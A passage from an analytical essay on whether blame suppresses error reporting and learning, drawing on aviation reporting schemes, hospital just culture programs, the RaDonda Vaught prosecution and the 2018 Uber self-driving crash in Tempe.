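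Such a large rise is good evidence that the old rules discouraged reporting, but it doesn't show how much the fear of punishment mattered. Some people may have started reporting because not reporting was now illegal, or because they no longer expected to read about themselves in a newspaper. The Danish authorities were also assessing their own reform. Still, the reports revealed many situations that could have led to an aircraft or vehicle entering a runway by mistake, and the authority and the air traffic service companies acted on the problem.

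### When it pays to stay silent

A simple model shows how these protections might work. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a pilot has made an error that she could probably conceal. She reports it if:

penalty for a reported error < q × penalty for a concealed error + net value of reporting

Here q is the chance that someone discovers an error she has concealed. The net value of reporting is what she gains, such as the satisfaction of getting a hazard fixed, minus the trouble of filling in the form.

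Suppose q is 0.1, the penalty for a concealed error is 100 days' pay, and the net value of reporting is 2 days' pay. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 100 + 2 = 12 days' pay, so she reports an error if she would lose 11 days' pay for reporting it, but keeps quiet if she would lose 13.

The table shows how the limit moves when one of the numbers changes.

| Situation | Penalty above which she stays silent |
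|---|---|
| Original example | 12 |
| Better monitoring raises q to 0.3 | 32 |
| The penalty for concealment rises to 300 | 32 |
| A near miss that almost nobody could discover (q = 0.01) | 3 |
| Nobody reads the reports, so the net value falls to −4 | 6 |

Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded because they often leave no damage to investigate, so even a mild penalty can be enough to stop people from reporting them.

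Harsher penalties for reported errors can also weaken deterrence. At a penalty of 11 days' pay, the pilot reports her error. If her employer raises the penalty to 15, she conceals the error instead and takes a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 days' pay. The employer no longer gets the report, and her expected loss from an error falls from 11 days' pay to 10. Raising the penalty further to 50 makes no difference, because nobody reports and so nobody pays it.

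The ASRS brings the penalty for a reported error close to zero. It also gives pilots a reason to report, because filing a report gives them some protection if the FAA discovers the error anyway. Denmark removed the penalty for reporting and added one for staying silent. Under both approaches, someone who expects no penalty may take less care. The FAA limits this risk by denying protection for deliberate violations and to people it has recently found in violation.

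The model leaves out a lot, including what the pilot's colleagues would think of her, and it assumes that she knows she made an error and can estimate her chance of getting caught. But a nurse who notices she gave the wrong dose and an AI developer legally required to report incidents face a similar choice.

### China's death ceilings

In 2004, after a series of disasters in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces, China began to hold local officials responsible for accidental deaths by giving each province a "death ceiling". In the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), the economist Raymond Fisman gives the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300 workplace deaths for the year. Its leaders' careers would not suffer if they reported 1,300 deaths, but they would probably not be promoted if they reported 1,301.

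Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, roughly as much as the ceilings required. To check whether officials had manipulated the figures, Fisman and Yongxiang Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a result of 1 meant the province had exactly met its ceiling. Officials can make mines safer, but they can't control accidents precisely enough to stop at a particular number. If the reports were accurate, about as many provinces should have finished just above the ceiling as just below it.

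Instead, the results bunched at exactly 1 and just below, with a sharp break above. The break appeared only in the annual totals, the ones that affected promotions, and not in the figures for the first three quarters of the year. Fisman and Wang concluded that officials had very likely manipulated the numbers.

Fisman does not claim that any deaths went unreported, since bodies are hard to hide, but officials may have some freedom in how they classify a death. He compares this to stories about Chicago police who, under pressure to reduce homicides, reclassified some as natural deaths.

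Some of the bunching could reflect a real reduction in deaths. An official with 1,290 deaths by early December might close the most dangerous mines for the rest of the year. This seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because a single fire or collapse can kill dozens of people and take a province well past its limit. Part of the 45% fall may well be real, but the bunching doesn't show how much. Fisman objects only to the failure to anticipate how people will respond to strong incentives, not to the incentives themselves.

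Comparing the Chinese officials with the Danish pilots can't isolate the effect of fear, because the officials were not reporting their own mistakes and their situation differed in almost every other way. The comparison does show that part (c) can apply to a statistic as hard to falsify as a death count. A safety inspector who used those figures to find the most dangerous industries could pick the wrong ones, because a misclassified death may disappear from the category where it belongs.

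### Thousands of reports before a collision

American air traffic managers also had reason to prefer few reports. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. At its hearing on the accident, the NTSB heard that FAA air traffic staff feared retaliation. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

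Even so, the FAA had plenty of reports. According to FlightGlobal, a voluntary reporting system contained 15,214 cases of commercial aircraft and helicopters coming close together near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. More than 80 were serious, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). The FAA mostly checked events one at a time for rule violations, and it missed the pattern. Local controllers had also raised concerns about known conflict areas, but the FAA did not act on their recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

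Investigators found that a faulty instrument probably led the helicopter's pilots to think they were 100 feet lower than they were, and that communication between the pilots and the controller was incomplete. The investigators could have stopped there and blamed the controller or the Army crew, but the NTSB put the FAA's decisions first in its finding of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data.

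This complicates part (d), because another thousand reports might have made little difference to an agency that only checked each one for a violation.

### What airlines learn from their accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked which accidents airlines learn the most from. They suspected that an airline learns little if its accidents all seem to have the same simple cause, especially pilot error, because it can dismiss or transfer the pilot and assume that no problem remains. If the accidents have many different causes, the airline may have to look further. Dismissing the pilot and looking no further is close to part (b), in which a dismissal takes the place of a repair.

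An executive gave the example of an airline where a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and the ice caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace the drive covers on a plane's engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked for a common cause and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had encouraged both the pilot and the mechanics to hurry. It would probably have missed this if it had looked only at the pilot's decision.

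To test the idea, Haunschild and Sullivan collected 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as mechanical or pilot error, and measured their variety with this formula:

variety = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of causes in a category, and the sum covers all categories. An accident with only one cause scores 0, and one with four causes from four different categories scores 1.39.

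Airlines whose recent accidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents and incidents. After allowing for the number and severity of earlier accidents and for the airline's size, age and profits, an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes reduced the later rate by about 0.88 per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. The benefit was mainly at airlines that fly few types of aircraft. Airlines with more varied fleets seemed to learn from other airlines' experience and benefit from better technology instead.

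The study supports the argument about blame only indirectly, because it measured the causes of accidents, not whether airlines dismissed anyone. Another possible explanation is that an airline's openness with investigators both helps them find more causes and makes the airline safer.

Haunschild and Sullivan also cite a study by Morris and Moore in which private pilots learned more from their accidents than airline pilots did. Morris and Moore attributed the difference to airline pilots having to answer to supervisors. The result could mean that blame hinders learning, but private pilots may instead have had more left to learn.

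Airlines seem to learn less reliably from near misses than from accidents. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. This is a problem for any reporting system, because many reports describe flights that ended safely, and someone has to recognize that those flights could have ended badly.

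### Rocket launches and a statistical trap

Rocket launches offer another way to study learning because their failures are hard to conceal, as the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out. Fear of punishment therefore has little effect on how many failures are counted. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn*, found that launch organizations learned more from failures than from successes and retained the lessons of failure longer.

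A common method in research on learning from failure can make organizations appear to learn when they haven't. Researchers often use an organization's counts of past successes and failures to predict whether its next attempt will fail. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of what had happened before. In one simulation with six failures, each past failure seemed to lower the chance of another by about three percentage points, and the result was statistically significant. Repeated simulations with new random data also kept producing misleading results.

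The error comes from how the counts of past successes and failures grow. After an organization's second failure, its failure count stays at two while its successes accumulate, until it fails a third time. Among its attempts with two past failures, the one that fails is therefore always the one with the most past successes. The same thing happens after every failure, so past successes seem to raise the chance of failure and past failures seem to lower it.

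Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants in the United States. By the usual method, hospitals again appeared to learn from failure, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as in random data. When Bennett and Snyder looked instead at the outcome of the previous operation, they found little evidence of learning. If anything, a patient was more likely to die within a day of surgery if the previous patient had.

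The critics list both *Failing to Learn* and *Learning from Complexity* among studies that use similar models, but they do not claim to refute either, since further adjustments may reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai's result seems more vulnerable because their model uses running totals of both successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only accidents from the previous three years, and their main finding concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of failures. Strategy Science (2026) gave the criticism its best paper award nine years after publishing it.

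### More reports are not the same as fewer accidents

The main weakness in the case for protected reporting is that an increase in reports does not show that accidents have fallen. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not check whether the reports it receives are accurate, and people choose which events to report. When reports to a separate program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) fell in 2025, the foundation suggested that flying might have become safer, but warned that fewer employees might be taking part (AIN, *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops*, 2025). ACSF (2026) described its data as useful for finding where risk is concentrated, but not yet good enough to measure how much the risk has changed.

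Accident rates are a better measure, but aircraft, training and regulation also improved, so the rates don't isolate the effect of reporting. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60, 9.1 in 1971–75 and 3.8 in 1981–86, according to figures that Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce. Most of its improvement therefore came before NASA opened the ASRS. Delta's record looks much more favorable to the system, because its rate rose from 10.9 to 11.6 between the first two periods, then fell to 1.6 in the third.

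Reporting may also have contributed to some of those other changes. NASA says ASRS reports helped shape a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions during critical parts of a flight, as well as crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and work together. It also traces the beginnings of an automatic collision-warning system to the ASRS. Reports could plausibly have made flights safer in these ways, but NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

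The ASRS was open to every American airline from the start, so researchers have no group of similar airlines without it to use as a comparison. They could compare Denmark with neighboring countries that changed their laws later, but serious accidents are so rare in a country that small that an effect might take decades to appear.

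## Hospitals: error reporting, just culture programs and case reviews

Hospitals record far more errors than airlines have accidents, and they have many similar wards to compare. In the 1990s the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson studied eight wards, expecting well-run teams to make fewer drug errors. Instead, the wards whose staff thought most highly of their managers had the most recorded errors.

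### More errors on the better-led wards

Edmondson picked the wards at random from two urban teaching hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, describes how trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the wards and collecting confidential reports. The rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Staff separately filled in a survey about their ward. The rank correlation between recorded errors and the quality of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, and recorded errors were just as closely related to how well staff got on.

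Good managers might somehow cause mistakes, but it seems likelier that more of their staff's mistakes come to light:

recorded errors = actual errors × share that come to light

Suppose staff on one ward, who report errors openly, make 20 errors per 1,000 patient days and report 80% of them, so the ward records 16. Staff on another ward, who are afraid to report errors, make 30 but report only 20%, so the ward records 6. A hospital director who saw only the recorded figures would wrongly conclude that the second ward was safer.

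Several of Edmondson's results point to this explanation. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to how a ward was run, so the investigators were not just finding more of everything on the better-led wards. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 with errors that also showed up in the charts, as one would expect if coaching mainly affected people's willingness to report. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the wards and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, his ranking closely matched the error rates. On the most authoritarian ward, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes another nurse who felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

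With only eight wards, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be partly chance. Survey scores for willingness to report correlated with recorded errors at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not measure the true number of errors, because nobody can count hidden ones. Her study is good evidence for part (c) of the substitution claim, that people who expect punishment report fewer errors. It does not test part (d), because she did not follow the wards to see whether the open ones became safer.

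### Sorting a medication error

Many just culture programs use a series of questions, based on the work of James Reason and the safety consultant David Marx, to distinguish honest errors from risky choices and recklessness.

Suppose a nurse on a night shift has to flush a patient's drip with weak heparin, a blood thinner. She picks up a vial of strong heparin from the next compartment, which has almost the same label, and the patient bleeds badly but recovers. The hospital requires nurses to scan the barcode on every vial. Her manager would work through questions like these:

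1. Did she intend to cause harm, or was she drunk or ill? If so, the case needs a different procedure.
2. Did she skip a safeguard that she knew about and could have used? If not, she made an honest error.
3. If she did skip it, did she realize how dangerous that was? If she underestimated the danger, or the whole ward had stopped noticing it, her behavior was "at-risk". If she knew the danger and had no good reason to accept it, she was reckless.
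4. Would other nurses with the same training have done the same in her place? If most would have, the manager should look at the ward's habits before judging her.

The table shows how different facts lead to different responses.

| What the manager finds | Category | Response to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty scanner accepted the wrong vial | Honest error | Support |
| She skipped the scan, as most of the ward does when the scanner is slow | At-risk behavior | Coaching |
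| A pharmacist had told her that night that the vials were mixed up, and she skipped the scan to finish early | Reckless behavior | Discipline |

The category should not depend on how badly the patient bled. These questions only settle how to treat the nurse, and in all three cases the two vials are still next to each other with almost the same label. Just culture also calls for hospitals to correct such hazards, here by moving the vials apart.

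People often disagree about how to classify unsafe acts. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) asked 449 people in Spain to classify unsafe care shown in short animated videos. The participants included clinicians, managers, journalists and patients' representatives. Only 48.4% of their classifications matched the researchers' predetermined answers, compared with about a third expected from guessing. Agreement was highest for reckless acts, at 67.4%.

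The researchers' answers were also a matter of judgment, so an answer that differed from theirs was not always wrong. Lorenzo and colleagues also excluded anyone who had served on a just culture committee, and such people might agree more often. But none of the videos ended in a death, because the researchers did not want the outcome to sway people's judgments, as it could when a committee meets after a real death.

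### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was supposed to receive a sedative called Versed. Her nurse, RaDonda Vaught, instead gave her vecuronium, a drug that paralyzes the muscles, and Murphey died.

Prosecutors argued that Vaught had ignored one warning after another. She had switched a computerized medicine cabinet into "override" mode, which let her take out drugs that nobody had prescribed for Murphey. Consultant360's *Legal Pearls* reports that, according to prosecutors, she then chose the first drug whose name began with "VE" and missed a red cap that warned of a paralyzing agent. She also failed to notice that vecuronium is a powder, while Versed is a liquid. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that the district attorney's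 office described the case as an indictment of one careless nurse, not of the profession.

Vaught admitted the error once it came to light, and her lawyers argued that an honest mistake should not be a crime. Other nurses told KFF Health News that many hospitals routinely use overrides to get drugs quickly. Nursing and medical organizations warned that the prosecution would make nurses less open about mistakes.

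Vaught's use of the override looks like at-risk behavior at most, if so many nurses did it. Her failure to act on the red cap's warning is harder to classify, because it was reckless only if she took the warning in and consciously disregarded it. Criminal law can punish conduct that would not count as reckless under a just culture program, because criminal negligence also covers serious dangers that a person should have noticed but did not. In March 2022 the jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offense than the reckless homicide she was charged with, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult.

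One can reasonably argue for removing such a nurse from practice without prosecuting her, because someone who misses several warnings about a lethal drug may be unsafe to practice whether or not she realized the danger. The Tennessee Board of Nursing revoked Vaught's license, and in 2025 the state's Court of Appeals refused to restore it, according to *Tennessee court denies RaDonda Vaught's bid to reinstate nursing license* in Becker's Hospital Review. Vaught told the criminal court that prison would serve no public interest, because she could not repeat the error without a license.

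Murphey's son said she would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, but her widower wanted the maximum sentence of eight years. The judge gave Vaught three years' probation, after which the court would expunge the conviction. According to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, the judge noted that a prison sentence might discourage other nurses from reporting their errors.

Theresa Collins, a travel nurse from Georgia, told KFF Health News that because of Vaught's trial she would no longer use the override for anything beyond basic saline, even if that delayed a patient's care. Her decision makes an error like Vaught's less likely but could harm a patient who needs a drug urgently.

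Vaught's conviction did not change how any hospital stores its drugs, though the judge hoped that new policies on matters such as drug storage would prevent another death like Murphey's, according to The Hospitalist. Federal inspectors had also faulted Vanderbilt in 2018, partly for not reporting the fatal error to the state as required.

### Does the threat of lawsuits hide errors?

Prosecutions like Vaught's are very rare, but malpractice lawsuits are a much more familiar threat. Many people in patient safety believe this threat keeps errors hidden. Lorenzo and colleagues list legal exposure among the main barriers to open discussion.

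The law professors David Hyman and Charles Silver objected in 2005 that this belief lacks good evidence. They argued that doctors were reluctant to discuss mistakes long before lawsuits became common, and that liability has sometimes made medicine safer. Their best example is anesthesia. In the 1980s American anesthesiologists, who were paying high insurance premiums, began studying closed malpractice claims to learn how patients were harmed. The profession adopted better monitoring, and both injuries and premiums fell. If Hyman and Silver are right about the reason, the threat of liability led the profession to fix the causes of harm, contrary to part (b), the claim that punishment takes the place of repairs.

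One reply is that claims files cover only injuries serious enough to sue over. They contain nothing about a wrong vial that a nurse notices just before she injects it, so the hospital learns about it only if she reports it. Another reply is that fear can keep people quiet even when they are very unlikely to be sued. Defenders of the usual view can also point to the rise in Danish aviation reports, but Denmark's reform protected people from prosecution, not from claims for compensation.

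Edmondson's results give Hyman and Silver some support. Wards in the same hospital work under the same malpractice law, yet their recorded error rates differed greatly and varied with how staff saw their nurse manager. The law may still discourage reporting on every ward, but it cannot explain those differences. A hospital that wants more reports may therefore achieve more by changing how its managers react to errors than by waiting for malpractice reform.

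### What just culture programs have achieved

Marc Edwards, a physician, surveyed American hospitals about just culture and compared their answers with public quality ratings and a large survey of hospital staff. He found no association between just culture and the quality ratings, according to AHRQ PSNet's *An assessment of the impact of just culture* (2018), a summary from the US government's agency for health care quality. Staff also had not reported any improvement in how their hospitals responded to errors.

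Physician's Weekly (2018) reports that 211 of the 270 hospitals that replied had adopted just culture. Yet in the staff survey, just over half of respondents felt that their mistakes were held against them. Only 25 of the 270 hospitals named self-reporting as one of their three main sources of cases for review by colleagues, and having a just culture program made no difference to whether they did. The 33 hospitals that considered their program a strong success had a somewhat better review process. Edwards advised hospital leaders to be cautious about just culture until someone proves that it works.

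His null result does not show that just culture fails. Hospitals decided for themselves whether they had adopted it, and some may have done little more than write a policy. Only 59 hospitals in the comparison had no program, and quality ratings depend on many things besides how a hospital treats errors.

A hospital can have a just culture policy that its staff don't trust. Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023), in *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers at an English hospital trust and observed five meetings that reviewed incidents and deaths. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, the trust's procedures were largely fair, but staff had no shared understanding of what just culture meant and some were still afraid.

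Some critics object to sorting people by culpability, because the people with power decide who was reckless. They prefer a restorative just culture, in which the hospital asks who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it. Mersey Care, a mental health and community trust in the Liverpool area with about 8,000 staff, introduced this approach in 2016. It stopped suspending staff after incidents unless there was evidence of a threat, and replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone affected.

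In *Restorative Just Culture*, Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019) found that disciplinary cases and suspensions in two of the trust's divisions fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017. The researchers estimated the financial benefit at about £2.5 million.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The trust had decided to suspend fewer people, so the fall in suspensions mainly shows that it carried out the policy. The period in which reports rose began two years before the program, and Kaur and colleagues assumed that the true number of incidents had stayed about the same. They arrived at £2.5 million by identifying about £5 million in savings and attributing half to the program. They had no comparison trust, and two of them were executives at Mersey Care. They interviewed mainly managers, and Edwards had found that managers rate their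 hospital's response to error about 20% more favorably than other staff do. They also did not measure whether harm to patients fell.

*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. Forty examined the distress or recovery of the staff involved, and staff generally did better where the organization was supportive and did not punish error. But only five studies looked at safety outcomes other than reporting and disclosure, and none followed staff over time to see whether they reported more errors or spoke up more often.

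One of the five, a support program for intensive-care nurses, recorded 33 adverse events in the year after it began, down from 50 in an earlier year. The program also changed how nurses reported adverse events, so the two counts are hard to compare. Kyriakeli and colleagues concluded that the research does not show that any of these approaches reduces harm to patients.

### What case reviews recommend

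Even if staff report everything, a hospital has to work out what to change. Many hospitals use root cause analysis, a structured inquiry that traces an incident back from the final error to the conditions behind it. After the heparin error, a review team might remind nurses to read labels, have a second nurse check each vial, or remove strong heparin from the ward. Removing it is more reliable than a reminder because it keeps nurses from picking up a strong vial even when they forget to read the label.

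Hospital reviewers often settle for a reminder to staff. Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 root cause analyses conducted over eight years at an American academic medical center. Training was the most common type of solution, and the same types of incident kept happening despite repeated analyses.

In late 2018, a mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast adopted a restorative approach to try to improve its incident reviews by removing blame. It included the clinical team in the reviews and trained reviewers to make stronger recommendations. *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion* (Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, 2022) compared the results with the previous two years. The share of staff who feared disciplinary action fell from 34.9% to 27.3%, and the share who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly rose from 25.3% to 40.3%.

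The recommendations improved less. Auditors rated a recommendation as weak if it relied on individual behavior, such as a new rule or a warning, and as strong if it simplified a process, standardized care or strengthened clinical governance. The share of weak recommendations fell from 73.2% under the old system to 61.3% under the new one. Only 8% were strong. The reviewers rated 16.7% as strong, so they may not always have recognized weak recommendations.

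Even the modest improvement may not be due to the new approach. All 39 incidents in the earlier period involved death or permanent harm, and most were suicides. Fewer than half of the 19 later incidents were that serious, and some of the less serious ones may have been easier to prevent. The service also trained its reviewers at the same time as it removed blame, so the two effects cannot be separated.

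Much better evidence supports debriefs, in which people discuss their own performance soon after an event. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. The effect was 0.67 standard deviations, so a typical team or person with a debrief did better than about three quarters of those without one. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) pooled 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79.

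These results are stronger evidence that debriefs improve skills than that they lead to repairs. A surgical team can communicate better in its next operation after discussing the last one because its communication is under its control, whereas a ward team does not control the labels involved in the heparin error, however good its debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also defined a debrief as a discussion meant for learning, not for appraising people, so their average does not show how much the absence of blame contributes.

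Many problems in hospitals go unfixed even when nobody has much reason to fear blame. Anita Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals chosen for their reputation for good nursing. The nurses ran into about one problem an hour, such as missing supplies or equipment. Reporting a missing supply is much less risky than admitting an error, yet in 93% of cases the nurses worked around the problem, for example by taking supplies from the next ward, and told nobody who might have fixed the cause. They had little time to do more, and hospitals tended to admire nurses who coped on their own.

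Dropping blame may help a hospital find out what needs fixing, but it does not by itself fix the problem. Even after an honest account of the heparin error, a review team may recommend a reminder because it can send one that afternoon, whereas taking concentrated heparin off the ward requires persuading the pharmacy and the doctors who sometimes need the drug urgently.

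## Self-driving cars: Uber's safety driver and Cruise's executives

In a self-driving car, software does the driving and people are supposed to catch its mistakes, so it is harder to say whose error caused a crash than when a nurse picks up the wrong vial. After two crashes in the United States, the blame fell on people of very different rank. Prosecutors charged the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's chief executive and other leaders lost their jobs.

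### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table shows what happened, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

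| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Eyes on the road |
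| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes over | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. It relied on the driver to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether, not if it would just reduce the force of the impact.

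The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British research group's track test, a standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

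Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the bottom of the center console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. According to records, a television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers said she was looking at a work phone on her knee while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

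### What Uber had decided before the crash

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to test more cars. A new tablet made the recording easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she was distracted.

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and each uneventful trip gave her less reason to expect trouble. The NTSB calls the resulting loss of attention "automation complacency" and found that Uber had not done enough to counter it. Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage unless someone had reported a problem.

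Through those occasional checks, Uber had already caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. During the same period, it removed the second person from its cars and did not introduce routine checks. This resembles Wells Fargo, which kept dismissing bankers without asking why so many cheated. But Uber removed the second person to expand its testing, and nothing suggests that it would have acted differently if it had kept the nine drivers it dismissed.

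Robbie Miller, a manager, also warned senior executives by email five days before Herzberg died. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to The Information. He thought the software was dangerous and the drivers poorly trained, and he complained that Uber kept drivers who repeatedly made mistakes. He also cited accidents that nobody had promptly investigated, according to Smart Cities Dive. Miller wanted a safer way of working as well as stricter treatment of bad drivers. He wanted Uber to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

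Uber's own records list 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Still, Uber had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

### The driver's conviction and the company's repairs

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

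Visual Expert, a site that analyzes the human side of accidents, argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own account of how poorly people supervise automation. The two are compatible, because a predictable distraction can still cause a crash. But the order in which the NTSB lists causes affects how people read its finding. After the 2025 midair collision in Washington, the NTSB listed the aviation regulator's decisions first, and it could have listed Uber's first here.

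The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law bars lawyers from using its reports in lawsuits for damages. Criminal charges were up to the local prosecutor's office, which passed the case to another county because it had worked with Uber before. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but her letter doesn't explain why. She returned the case to the first office, which could then consider charges against the driver. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

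In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In court her lawyer said that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

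By the time prosecutors charged her, Uber had already changed much of what the NTSB criticized. It stopped testing on public roads immediately after the crash and resumed nine months later with these changes:

- Two people sat in every test car, and a camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
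- The software no longer delayed braking, and it kept track of where people had been even when it reclassified them.
- A new safety department, separate from the people developing the cars, took over driver training and operational safety. Any employee could ask for testing to stop.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was testing its own fix against a crash it already knew about, so this doesn't show how the car would handle a different unexpected situation. But the changes address both the software and the driver's working conditions.

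This counts against part (b) of the substitution claim, that punishment takes the place of repairs. The punishment came from prosecutors and took more than five years, while Uber faced a federal investigation and a state ban on testing from the start. Uber suspended Vasquez after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation that May, but pointing to her departure would hardly have satisfied investigators.

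### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them.

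Suppose a warehouse robot can injure someone in half a second, and the worker beside it needs a full second to reach and press the stop button. If the robot hurts someone, the company can truthfully say that the worker failed to stop it, even though she never had a real chance to. Her main function is then to be held responsible for injuries she can't prevent, whether or not anyone intended that.

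Vasquez only partly fits the idea. She had a steering wheel, a brake and enough time to use them, and she knew that Uber banned phones. However, Uber chose to delay the car's braking, switch off Volvo's system and have her work alone at a task that people do badly. The prosecution addressed her choices but not Uber's. It is fair to hold her responsible for looking away, but misleading to treat that as the whole explanation, because another driver in her position might well have become distracted too.

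Ordinary drivers can end up in a similar position. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) describes crashing while using Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires constant human supervision. Krikorian argues that drivers pay less attention when the system performs almost perfectly, and that the data Tesla records often leaves them legally responsible. A company could reduce this risk by monitoring drivers' attention, as Uber eventually did, or by building a system that does not need someone to take over within a second or two.

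### How people divide blame between a driver and a car

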